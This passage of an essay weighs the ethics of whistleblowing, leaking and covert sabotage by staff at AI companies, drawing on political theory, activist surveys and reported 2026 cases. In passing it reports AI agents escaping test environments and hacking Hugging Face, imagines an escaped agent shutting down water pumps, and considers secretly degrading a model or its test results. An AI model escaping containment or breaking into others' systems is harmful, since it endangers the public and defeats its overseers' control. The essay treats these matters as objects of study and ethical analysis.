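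Choosing the imaginary voters is also difficult. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to carry out an act only because they thought it was a bad idea and never acquired them. Counting only those who can act would leave these people out. AI companies have a similar problem, because some of the people most worried about the technology have resigned or never applied for a job there. A vote among the staff would therefore favour going ahead with a new model. A vote among everyone the model could harm would be fairer, but an employee would have to guess the result, and she would be tempted to assume that the public agrees with her.

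### Companies also act alone

A company that builds a dangerous system makes a decision for everyone else too. Suppose five companies could each release a model that is too dangerous, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is about 41%. The decision therefore falls to the company that most underestimates the danger. Competition adds to the pressure on the others. Marks wrote that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

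This argument is a good reply to anyone who criticises employees for acting alone but accepts it from companies. It is also a strong argument for rules that apply to every company. But it doesn't make a saboteur's judgement more reliable. If the most optimistic company can launch a model and the most pessimistic engineer can cripple it, two outliers are fighting over a decision that belongs to the public. Bostrom and colleagues warn of a harmful tug-of-war between people who disagree. The engineer can also interfere only with her own employer, which may not be the most reckless company.

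### When waiting for agreement is the mistake

Requiring agreement has a drawback when the danger is real and hard to see. Suppose this time that the secret act would prevent a disaster, and that each of the ten employees has only a 20% chance of recognising this. If any one of them may act alone, there is an 89% chance that somebody does. If three have to agree, the chance is only 32%, so the rule that prevented most of the harmful acts in the earlier example would usually prevent this useful one too.

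Bostrom and colleagues address this objection by testing their principle on Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed it, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the lone dissenters who were right better than those who were wrong, and that a vote that included outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, because people used to defer too much to authority and the curse counteracted this.

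*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, notes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. In a workplace, fear of dismissal already stops many people from speaking up, so a further warning against acting alone may silence those who should be heard. This is a fair point about whistleblowing, but it applies less well to covert interference, because an employee who expects never to be caught has less fear to hold her back if she is wrong.

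### Letting other people judge

A limited disclosure can avoid much of this problem because it gives others evidence and leaves the decision to them. If a researcher reveals that a model failed a safety test, regulators can ask for the full results and check whether she read them correctly.

But disclosure can itself be the disputed act. In another of the paper's examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and have to decide whether to publish. Most think publishing is too dangerous, but one of them mentions the discovery at a conference and the details soon spread. Someone who released the instructions for building a dangerous AI system would likewise be deciding for everyone, and nobody could reverse the decision. The curse is much less of a worry when the leaker reveals only that a danger exists and what the evidence is.

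Coxon and Hubinger signed their warnings, and both got a response without publishing secret documents. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", Fortune (2026) reported. Within a week, Kapoor and Narayanan had published more than 13,000 words on their own view of the danger. If Hubinger had instead acted on his 10% estimate by secretly slowing Anthropic's work, Kapoor and Narayanan would have had nothing to answer.

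## What secret and open action have achieved at technology companies

The dispute over covert resistance is partly about whether it works. Liberals tend to think that a protest is much less effective when nobody knows who is behind it, while Delmas thinks some acts succeed only because they are secret. Her evidence comes mostly from governments and political movements. Technology workers have tried for years to change their employers' conduct through leaks, petitions, lawsuits and resignations, and their record allows a rough comparison of secret and open methods.

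### Counting what employees have done

Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, searched an archive of US newspapers for stories about employees of Google and Microsoft and found 11,859 articles, dating from the 1980s to March 2025. Two people screened the titles, which left 1,201 articles, then read those in full and kept 154. From these they extracted 153 actions that workers had taken to advance a political or social goal.

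Anonymous leaks to the media made up 33 of the 153 actions, or 22%, so leaking is already a common tactic at these two companies. Another 33 actions were mild internal protests, such as petitions and discussions on company forums, and 25 were lawsuits. Much of the activity had nothing to do with dangers to the public. The most common cause was pay, benefits and employment status, which accounted for 43 of the actions.

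The count records what workers did but not whether it worked, and it depends on what newspapers printed. Only about 40% of the actions also appeared in an existing database of collective action in the industry. A secret slowdown that succeeds never becomes news, so the count can't show how often employees try one.

### How activists rated 37 kinds of action

Abdalla also drew up a list of 37 kinds of action, from lobbying and strikes to leaks and sabotage, with help from eight current and former employees of large technology companies. He then showed the actions, four at a time, to activists who worked at Google or Microsoft or had recently left, and asked them to pick the one with the most impact and the one with the least. He didn't use a scale of high, medium and low because defining those levels might have biased the answers.

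There were 74 of these sets, and each action appeared in about eight. An action's score is the share of times raters picked it as most impactful, minus the share of times they picked it as least impactful. If a rater saw "striking" eight times and picked it as most impactful five times and least impactful once, its score would be 5/8 − 1/8 = 0.5. The raters judged immediate impact and risk in the same way.

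The table shows how eight groups of actions compared.

| Group of actions | Impact | Immediate impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and sabotage | Highest | Highest | Highest |
| Building a community, for example through a union | Second highest | Middle | Mostly low |
| Sharing information, including leaks | Among the highest | Among the highest | Middle |
| Protests and strikes | Moderate | Second highest | Third highest |
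| Building alternatives, such as competing products | Middle | Middle | Lowest |
| Quitting | Below the middle | Near the middle | Second highest |
| Legal action and lobbying | Among the lowest | At or near the lowest | Near the middle |
| Malicious compliance | Lowest | At or near the lowest | Near the lowest |

Malicious compliance, which includes doing the minimum and using a company's own procedures to slow it down, is the closest match to secretly withholding effort. The raters thought it achieved the least. They thought leaking achieved a great deal, and that leaking publicly achieved more than leaking anonymously but carried more risk. They also rated quitting in protest as much more effective than quitting quietly, and only slightly riskier.

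The top impact rating for violence and sabotage doesn't show that covert damage works. The group includes violence against people and infrastructure as well as sabotage of products and internal systems, so its average doesn't show what the raters thought of secretly damaging a product. Abdalla also left "impact" undefined so that the raters would use their own judgement, and an attack that costs a company millions can have a large impact without succeeding, if the company repairs the damage and carries on.

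There are more basic reasons to treat the ratings as weak evidence. Only five people rated a full set, and the others rated a small part. When Abdalla repeatedly split the raters in half at random, the two halves produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean the same order). But this agreement doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, because the raters were all activists at the same two companies and had probably learned from many of the same campaigns. The study also didn't check their ratings against the results of real actions. Abdalla presents the ratings as a picture of what activists believe, not as a universal guide to strategy.

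### Discreet action and the radical flank

Abdalla thinks public action usually has more impact, because it can inspire others and because a company can easily replace two protesters but not two thousand. But he defends discreet action in two situations. The first is when exposure would be too risky for the workers, such as those who are on visas or support several dependants. The second is when the action would fail if the company found out about it, such as quietly draining the company's resources.

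Abdalla's point about vulnerable workers is good, but his point about actions that need secrecy is less persuasive. Most of his examples of these are forms of malicious compliance, which his own raters rated lowest for impact, so an act can depend on secrecy and still achieve very little. He also expects that a company's safeguards may stop one saboteur but would probably fail against many. That gives a saboteur a reason to recruit colleagues, but each recruit makes the secret harder to keep.

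Abdalla mainly recommends that technology workers form a "radical flank", a faction with bolder aims and tactics than the rest of the movement. Moderates look reasonable next to radicals, so people in power may make concessions to the moderates to avoid something worse. His example is Martin Luther King, who warned from jail that Black Americans would turn to leaders such as Malcolm X if nonviolence got nowhere. In Abdalla's account, this contrast helped moderates win the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

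The studies that Abdalla cites give mixed support to this idea. Herbert Haines found that moderate civil rights groups received more outside money as radicals became more prominent between 1957 and 1970. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments about the animal rights and climate movements. Participants who read about a radical faction became more supportive of a moderate faction in the same movement. The radicals' tactics produced this effect, not their aims. But in a 2015 study of nonviolent campaigns, Tompkins found that violent flanks led to more repression, though they were not "necessarily detrimental" to a campaign's progress.

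All of this research concerns political movements whose radicals were visible, and the effect depends on people comparing the two factions. If nobody discovers an employee's sabotage, it can't make her moderate colleagues look reasonable. If managers discover it but can't tell who did it, they may suspect the moderates. Abdalla acknowledges that radicals who go too far can discredit the whole movement, and that many of the studies took place in democracies, which are very different from workplaces. He also points out that radicals don't have to be violent. Employees who strike or occupy an office could form a radical flank without hiding anything.

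His most recent example of successful sabotage is Palestine Action, a British group that he says closed more arms factories than over a year of mass protests did. The group attacked the arms companies from outside and publicised what it had done, so its success is weak evidence about whether secret sabotage by employees works.

### Project Maven and Project Dragonfly

The best-known successes of employee pressure came at Google in 2018. Under Project Maven, the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. Thousands of employees signed an open letter against the work and some resigned, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Most of Google's staff learned of Project Dragonfly, a plan for a censored search engine in China, from a news report based on leaked documents. More than a thousand employees signed a letter of protest, and the scientist Jack Poulson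 resigned over what he called a "forfeiture of our values". Google later abandoned the project.

The Dragonfly leak is good evidence that anonymous disclosure can work, because employees could not have protested against a project they had never heard of. But the leak worked by starting an open campaign, in which people argued under their own names and the company knew what they wanted.

The protests also had effects beyond the two projects. Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, and later in 2018 it dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract. The company removed both prohibitions in February 2025. But the *New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google in March 2026 because it had given up a military contract in 2018 after its employees protested.

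### How companies have adapted

Successes like these have become less frequent, according to Abdalla, partly because companies retaliate more against activism. In 2024, for example, Google dismissed about 50 people after employees staged sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Another reason is that companies sign contracts that bar them from cancelling in response to pressure from workers, so a manager who agrees with the protesters can't cancel without breaking the contract.

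Retaliation gives employees a reason to stay anonymous, but the clause binds the company after an anonymous leak just as it does after a petition. Employees therefore have the most influence before the company signs a contract. This makes early information more valuable and strengthens the case for leaks about deals that a company is negotiating in secret.

Covert interference has the practical advantage that it doesn't require the company to concede anything, so a clause that prevents concessions doesn't stop a saboteur. But Abdalla's paper gives no example of a technology company that changed course because its employees secretly slowed or damaged its work. Such cases would be hard to find even if they existed, so their absence doesn't prove that interference fails. Still, a would-be saboteur has very little evidence that the deception and the harm to colleagues would achieve anything.

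### An open campaign at Google DeepMind

Open action can fail too. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a research scientist's months-long effort to change the company's government contracts. In January 2026, after federal officers killed two people, Turner began by urging Google to stop supplying immigration agencies. He widened his campaign in February, when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He wanted Google to refuse any deal that let the military use its AI for all lawful purposes.

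He expected Google to ignore sit-ins, strikes and even the resignation of a hundred ordinary engineers, but thought it would listen to a few people it could hardly replace. He therefore focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal that crossed their red lines.

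Turner also took holiday to write a 25-page proposal for the contract. The proposal required human control over targeting and the use of force, and banned using AI to profile people who were not already under investigation. It called for a review body of senior staff to advise on contracts, and an annual report to Google's AI employees on any cases where the company had overruled that body.

Turner had some success. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, and the *New York Times* reported that Google researchers' participation had added to officials' doubts about the company. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but Turner says they never gave him an answer. More than 600 employees then signed a letter asking Google's chief executive to refuse classified work.

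Google signed anyway, the press reported in late April. Under the contract, Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Turner, who considers the restrictions non-binding, resigned. Dean left later in the year to launch a start-up, but no public information connects his departure to the deal.

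A leak played a small part in this campaign. Turner had asked people not to share the petition outside the company, but the *New York Times* reported on it. Readers learned that Google's own researchers objected, but the article did not stop the deal. Google had pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone swarm technology on February 11, after an internal ethics review. Turner began campaigning against the military deal about two weeks later, so the campaign can't explain the withdrawal.

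This is Turner's own account, and he warns that readers can't verify what he says about private conversations. But there is little doubt that his main effort failed and that he lost a job he loved over it. Staying and secretly slowing the work, as a supporter of covert resistance might have advised, would not have changed the terms of the contract, and Google could still have signed it. Turner's open campaign at least produced a published proposal that other companies can use.

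### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Employees of the leading AI companies had more success later in the year. The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures when it appeared, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and more people signed later. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Because so many executives signed, it is hard to treat the letter as pressure from employees on their leaders.

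Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was more confrontational. Nolan pointed out that other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but without such open support from important staff who stayed. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Coxon's resignation can't fully explain those calls, since Amodei had signed the letter about pacing AI two months earlier.

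At OpenAI, employees wanted their leaders to stop helping to block AI regulation. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress, and the group had said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Employees criticised the first donation, and in July some said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival group. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) described a split within OpenAI, with workers' political donations closer to Anthropic's position than to their leaders'.

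Brockman did not make the second donation. In a June message to staff, he said that he had no plans to give more and that he felt terrible about the group becoming "so much of a distraction for people here". The message is unusually direct evidence that employees' complaints mattered, though money that the group had expected by the end of March was already late.

The leak of Brockman's message did not cause his decision. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* published the story on September 30, more than three months after he had told his staff. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) followed two days later and drew on a set of internal messages. Through these leaks, outsiders, including employees of other companies, learned that open complaints had reached the president of OpenAI and that he had given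 way.

OpenAI also became friendlier to regulation. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill requiring independent audits. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers and other employees said they had helped bring about this change. They have unusual bargaining power, because the best AI researchers are scarce and some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. One OpenAI investor said chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. But this power has limits. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

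OpenAI explains its change of policy differently. A spokesperson said that the company welcomed internal debate, but that its positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology and how quickly that was advancing. Events partly support this. OpenAI's own models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then asked the state to toughen a safety law it had once opposed. Executives were also responding to a growing political backlash, and some hoped to shape rules they now thought were inevitable.

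Employees' pressure and the hacking incident probably reinforced each other, and no one can say how much each contributed. But the employees had bargaining power only because executives knew they were unhappy. Quietly doing the job badly, as the LessWrong post advised, would have lost them that power.

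## What each theory permits at an AI company

Leaks have helped change what technology companies do, while secret slowdowns have no comparable record. But an act can succeed and still be wrong, so an employee considering either also has to ask whether any of the theories would justify it.

No philosopher appears to have worked out what each theory permits the staff of AI companies to do. The Oxford legal scholar Charles Foster raises the question in *Whistleblowing*, where he asks readers whether they would feel entitled, or even obliged, to blow the whistle on an employer whose work threatened humanity's survival. According to *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), a paper about AI systems that might report wrongdoing themselves, research on whistleblowers in the technology industry has concentrated on protecting them and has largely ignored the fact that whistleblowing breaks rules and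 can be wrong. The verdicts below are therefore inferences from what the theorists wrote about other cases, and some of the theorists might reject them.

### Verdicts on the four acts

| | Protected report | Anonymous unauthorised disclosure | Secretly withheld effort | Covert damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Permitted | No defence | No defence; refuse openly | No defence |
| Later liberals | Permitted | Civil only if the leaker later comes forward | No clear defence | At most a last resort that somebody later answers for |
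| Delmas | Permitted, perhaps required | Permitted under conditions | Open; needs its own ethics | Open; must at least pass the tests for defensive harm |
| Defensive theories | Permitted, and usually has to come first | Permitted if it averts a serious wrong | Only against grave harm, when nothing milder would work | The same, and harder to satisfy |
| Radical democrats | Permitted | Permitted as part of a collective protest | Only if collective and announced | Only if collective, announced and safe for people |

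"No defence" means that an employee can't use the theory to justify the act, not that the theory condemns it. Rawls, for example, thought some resistance outside his definition of civil disobedience was surely justified, but he didn't say when. Most of these writers had lawbreaking in mind, so where an act breaches only a contract, the table shows how their reasoning would apply.

Delmas and the defensive theorists both accept some anonymous leaks, but not always the same ones. Suppose a company is secretly training a model to imitate millions of private individuals, and the law allows it. Delmas could accept a leak about this because the public arguably ought to know and debate it. Brennan would accept the leak only if it prevented a severe injustice, and it may not. The defensive case is easy to make for a leak revealing that a model is about to go on sale with a lethal fault.

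When Delmas's theory is applied to companies instead of governments, the case against the leaker is weaker, because the leaker defies no democratic decision about secrecy. But citizens also have a weaker claim to a company's secrets than to their own government's. That claim is strongest when the company is putting the public at risk, and very weak for ordinary commercial secrets such as next year's prices.

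A lone leaker fits awkwardly into the radical democrats' account, because Celikates defines civil disobedience as collective. The leak about Google's Dragonfly project fits better because more than a thousand colleagues took up the cause, but a leaker can't know in advance whether anyone will.

### Reports that the law protects

All five positions permit a protected report, and Delmas's may require one, since the duty to resist that she argues for rules out doing nothing. A researcher who has evidence of a grave danger and a safe, lawful way to report it has few excuses for staying silent. She can still do wrong by reporting carelessly, since even a confidential accusation can harm an innocent colleague.

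California's SB 53 requires large developers to share reports from their anonymous internal channels with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. So a middle manager can't lawfully withhold a warning from the directors, though they can still ignore it. Older laws may also help. Delmas mentions the False Claims Act, which rewards people who help the US government recover money. An engineer who learned that her employer had lied to the Pentagon about a system's test results might be able to use it.

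European rules are broader in some ways. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Each member state decides whether companies and national authorities must accept anonymous reports, but a person who reports anonymously keeps her protection if she is later identified.

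The directive can even protect someone who goes to the press. She qualifies if she has already reported the breach to an authority that failed to take appropriate action within the deadline, usually three months, or if she has good reason to believe that the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public or that the authority is unlikely to deal with it. These conditions resemble Delmas's condition about trying lawful methods first. The report must concern a breach of law, but the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so neglecting such a risk can be a breach. An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's channel, though European law may do little to protect her job.

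These options weaken the case for disobedience. Ten years ago, an employee who found evidence of a concealed danger might have had to choose between leaking it and keeping quiet. If she can now take it to California's Attorney General, she has to justify going to a newspaper instead. She might have a good reason, such as the company's plan to release the system the next morning, but a general distrust of officials isn't enough.

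She also has to distinguish an authority that ignores her from one that disagrees with her. If nobody reads her report, the lawful route has failed. If investigators read everything and conclude that the danger is small, the route may have worked and she may be wrong. She can still appeal or resign, but she has less reason to trust her own judgement than before she reported.

SB 53 protects only certain safety staff when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. A programmer with the same evidence therefore has a better excuse for leaking it than they do, even though she probably knows less about the risk. But she could ask a protected colleague on the safety team to report the evidence for her, which weakens her excuse.

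Delmas wanted democracies to make internal channels more responsive, so that fewer people would resort to illegal leaks. She also wanted courts to let leakers argue in their defence that the public had a right to know. If an AI company sued a leaker, a similar defence would let a judge weigh the public's interest against the company's interest in secrecy. Without that defence, a leaker who comes forward, as liberals want, may have no chance to explain her reasons to the court.

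### The OpenAI dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed two safety researchers and a programme manager from its safety team. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026), an unnamed source told Bloomberg that the three had given company details, including some about the design of OpenAI's systems, to an outside group that tests AI models.

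The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, published a four-page letter under their own names a week later. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports what each said about the dismissals. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and he wrote that "talking to METR was my job." OpenAI had asked METR to audit the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Korbak said that OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR.

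Wang, the programme manager, said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced AI systems could still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied being the source of a September article in *The Information* about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model.

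OpenAI disputed their account, saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

Nobody has publicly shown that the three disclosed anything without permission, and none of them has admitted it, so the case is not an established example of covert resistance. It still shows how much a person would have to know before applying any of the theories.

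The case depends mostly on what OpenAI had authorised. If the company had permitted Korbak to share what he told METR, he was doing his job and has nothing to justify. If he said too much because he misunderstood a rule, that was a mistake rather than principled disobedience, which has to be deliberate. The theories apply only if someone knowingly went beyond their permission for reasons of conscience.

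Even then, a follower of Rawls would ask whether anyone had openly broken a law to appeal to the public. Telling a single auditor in confidence is not such an appeal. Later liberals would instead ask whether the person had taken responsibility. Although the three have spoken under their own names, they did so to deny the accusations, so they have not taken responsibility for what they are accused of.

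For Delmas, evidence that OpenAI was hiding a danger would count heavily in favour of disclosure, while design details that might help a rival would count against it. The two may be hard to separate if an auditor needs those details to understand why an agent escaped. She would also ask whether anyone had requested permission first, and how METR protected what it received. A defensive theorist would ask what harm METR could have prevented by having the information. A radical democrat would ask whether the three had acted together at all, since they say OpenAI gave them different reasons.

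The letter warned that abrupt dismissals like these "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", and that current employees were afraid to speak. The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke, if any, can't tell how to avoid breaking it. Some will keep quiet, and others may decide that anonymous leaks are safer than honest conversations with an auditor. But the company may have legitimate reasons for withholding details, such as protecting the information at issue.

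OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier, in April 2024, when it fired researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said the company dismissed him after he shared a safety document with outside researchers, according to *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026). The law gives little help in such cases. SB 53 does not protect reports to METR, although METR's staff may understand a failed safety test better than most officials.

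#### What a safety job requires

Delmas discusses an argument by Kimberley Brownlee that could help a safety researcher who has to choose between obeying a confidentiality rule and giving a warning. Brownlee distinguishes the formal rules of a job from the moral responsibilities that give the job its point. Rules are general and rigid, so they will sometimes conflict with those responsibilities. When they do, she thinks people should normally fulfill the responsibility.

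A safety researcher's responsibility is presumably to find dangers and make sure someone who can deal with them knows. If a confidentiality rule stops her from doing so, Brownlee's argument supports disclosure. But OpenAI told CBS News that its safety teams see internal information that requires deep trust. If a researcher discloses more than the warning requires, the company may show the next researcher less. So the argument supports disclosing evidence of the danger more strongly than disclosing everything she has.

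The theory does not support a safety researcher who secretly alters a model or its test results. Other people use her work to decide whether a system is safe, so falsifying that work defeats the purpose of her job as well as breaking its rules.

### Informing a decision and taking it

Suppose two researchers, Ruth and Colin, believe that their company's new model would help people make biological weapons. Ruth sends the model's test results to a regulator without permission. Colin secretly makes the model worse at biology.

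Ruth may be wrong, and others can challenge her. The regulator can repeat the tests, the company can argue that she misread them, and outside biologists can say whether the model contains any dangerous information that isn't already in textbooks. Colin has prevented that kind of argument. His employer and the regulator think they are deciding what to do about the company's best model, but he has already replaced it with another one.

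The strongest liberal objection to covert interference is that the employee makes a decision for other people without their knowledge, rather than giving them information and letting them decide, as disclosure does. The objection doesn't depend on reverence for the law or a wish to see lawbreakers suffer. Someone who thinks Ruth should stay anonymous and escape punishment can still object to what Colin did.

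Colin could reply that Ruth also changes the outcome, since the company may cancel the model after the regulator gets involved. But the company or the regulator would make that choice, for reasons others can examine. The reply is stronger when releasing the information would itself do the damage, as with instructions for a weapon.

Colin also leaves nobody to answer for a mistake. Answering for it includes explaining how it happened as well as accepting punishment. When a bridge collapses, the engineer who designed it can tell investigators what she assumed, and they can check other bridges designed on the same assumption. If Colin's change makes the model give bad advice about an infection, investigators will look for the cause in the company's training data or methods, and may correct something that was never wrong. The alteration would remain in use even if Colin changed his mind, left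 the company or died.

An anonymous leaker doesn't answer for her mistakes in person either, but others can check the documents she leaks and refute her public claim.

#### When withholding effort decides for others

The objection applies to only some withheld effort. A researcher who has lost enthusiasm and stops suggesting ideas isn't making a decision for anyone. Her manager can see that she produces less and can talk to her, move her or replace her. Henry David Thoreau thought people had a duty to stop giving practical support to an enormous wrong, but not to devote themselves to ending it. Someone who quietly does no more than her contract requires has at least begun to withdraw her support, though Thoreau told an official who asked what to do that he should resign.

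Now suppose she solves a problem that has been holding back a dangerous project, and tells her colleagues that it can't be solved. The company will plan around her false report. Governments may do the same, if officials rely on what the leading developers tell them about AI progress. A legislature that thinks it has three years to write a law may have only one, because another company could solve the same problem next month. Her lie might delay the danger a little while leaving everyone else less prepared for it.

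#### The labour tradition

Some radicals would reject the demand that workers inform a decision rather than make it. In *From Bioethics to AI Ethics*, the philosopher Mich Ciurria (2026) recommends the sabotage practised by eighteenth-century workers as a model for resisting exploitation and environmental damage by technology companies. In the early twentieth century, the French anarchist Émile Pouget defended slowdowns and deliberate bad work as weapons in the struggle between workers and employers. He wanted workers to have enough power to force employers to give way without having to persuade them.

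Pouget also claimed that workers' sabotage hurt employers only financially, while capitalism ruined workers' health. This contrast is important to his case but hard to preserve at an AI company. If tailors deliberately cut cloth to the wrong pattern, the shop loses money and customers see at once that the coats don't fit. But a person who asks an altered model for medical or legal advice may never notice that anything is wrong.

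### People who rely on the altered system

Colin wants to protect the public, but his change could harm members of the public who use the model. Suppose a pharmacist asks it whether two drugs are safe together. The company has tested this ability and published the results, and she reasonably consults the model alongside her reference books. If Colin's change has also made the model less accurate about drugs, the published results no longer apply to the product she is using. She accepted the risk of ordinary errors but had no chance to accept the risk his change added.

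Colin may have meant to remove only dangerous knowledge, but abilities in a large AI model overlap, and someone working in secret can't ask colleagues to check what else has changed. A company that removed the same knowledge openly could test the model on thousands of ordinary questions and tell pharmacists what it no longer does well. Removing the knowledge openly is therefore safer, even when the aim is the same.

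Colleagues also vouch for the system. The manager who signs the model's safety report unknowingly signs a false statement. If the model later harms a patient, lawyers will ask her why she approved it, and she will have no explanation. An employee who refuses to sign, by contrast, mainly puts herself at risk.

The damage to safety work may be the worst, because that work depends on knowing why a model behaves as it does. Colin has made one model less dangerous, but testers who find that it can't help with a biological weapon will conclude that models of this size lack the ability. The company may then underestimate the next model, which Colin hasn't touched, and relax its precautions.

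Secret changes would also confuse investigators. When METR audited the Hugging Face incident, it needed to find out why OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers. If an employee might have tampered with a system, investigators will find it much harder to tell whether its bad behaviour came from its training. They could dismiss a real warning as sabotage, or spend months studying a fault that an employee planted.

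Sabotage would also harm other people who worry about safety. Delmas notes that in politics, distrust of one official tends to spread to the whole agency and then to other agencies. An AI company that caught a saboteur on its safety team would have an obvious reason to restrict the team's access to its most powerful models. The three people OpenAI dismissed feared that it would use their firing to justify giving outside auditors less access, and proven sabotage would give any company a much stronger justification.

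### A catastrophe with no other remedy

The best reply to these objections is an example of an emergency. Constantin reports that OpenAI once took two and a half hours to stop an agent that had escaped from its test environment. Suppose an engineer on a night shift at an AI company sees an escaped agent shutting down a city's water pumps. Her manager tells her to leave it running because he doesn't want to lose an expensive experiment. She calls everyone above him, and nobody answers. She stops the agent and lets her manager believe that it crashed.

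Hardly anyone would blame an employee who deceives her manager and destroys the company's experiment when people could die if she waits for permission. A liberal can approve without changing his theory of protest, because she is rescuing people, not protesting. But if covert damage can be right in this case, the liberal objection to it can't be absolute.

But the case meets a long list of conditions, most of which a typical secret slowdown does not meet. The table combines requirements from several of the theories.

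| Condition | The engineer at night | A secret slowdown lasting months |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real and grave | She can see it happening | Experts dispute it |
| Nobody with authority can act in time | She has tried to reach them | There is time to report it |
| No open or milder act would work | Her manager has refused | Disclosure and resignation are usually still possible |
| The act will probably prevent the harm | Stopping the agent ends the attack | Colleagues or a rival may make up the delay |
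| Innocent people lose much less than they gain | The company loses one experiment | Users, colleagues and testers rely on false information |
| The act affects only the dangerous activity | She stops one agent | Useful work often suffers too |
| Somebody answers for it afterwards | She can explain in the morning | It works only while nobody knows |

An employee may be mistaken about any of the first five, since they are facts or predictions about the world. If she is 90% sure of each and her errors are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9^5, or about 59%. If she is 80% sure of each, it is about 33%. Real errors are seldom independent, and a person may sometimes act without being sure of everything. But someone who feels fairly confident at every step can easily overestimate the strength of her whole case.

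Withheld effort is especially hard to justify under a requirement of urgency. Working slowly takes weeks or months to have any effect, which leaves time for lawful options, and it won't prevent a catastrophe that is an hour away. Covert damage can work quickly enough, but it is more likely to hurt people who rely on the system.

The emergency also justifies much less secrecy than a saboteur needs. The engineer has to hide what she is doing from her manager only until the agent has stopped. She should then make a protected report, because other people need to know that the agent escaped, that the manager refused to act and that the system didn't simply crash. If she fears retaliation, she can report to the Attorney General instead of her employer.

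A defender of longer resistance could point to an emergency that unfolds over months. Suppose a company's executives are secretly training a model to obey only them and plan to use it to seize control of the government. The regulators are helping them. Reporting the plan through official channels would only warn the conspirators, so an engineer who sabotages the model for months may have no lawful alternative.

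The liberal argument for openness is much weaker here because it assumes a nearly just society. Delmas's presumption against leaking is also much weaker, and a defensive theorist could treat the executives as attackers. Whether the engineer may sabotage the model would then depend mostly on whether the sabotage would work and whom else it would hurt.

She still has to consider disclosure. If one honest court, newspaper, legislature or foreign government could stop the plan, giving the evidence to that institution would probably be safer than tampering with a powerful model on her own. She would also need far better evidence that the regulators had joined the conspiracy than the Capitol rioters had for their claim that the election was stolen.
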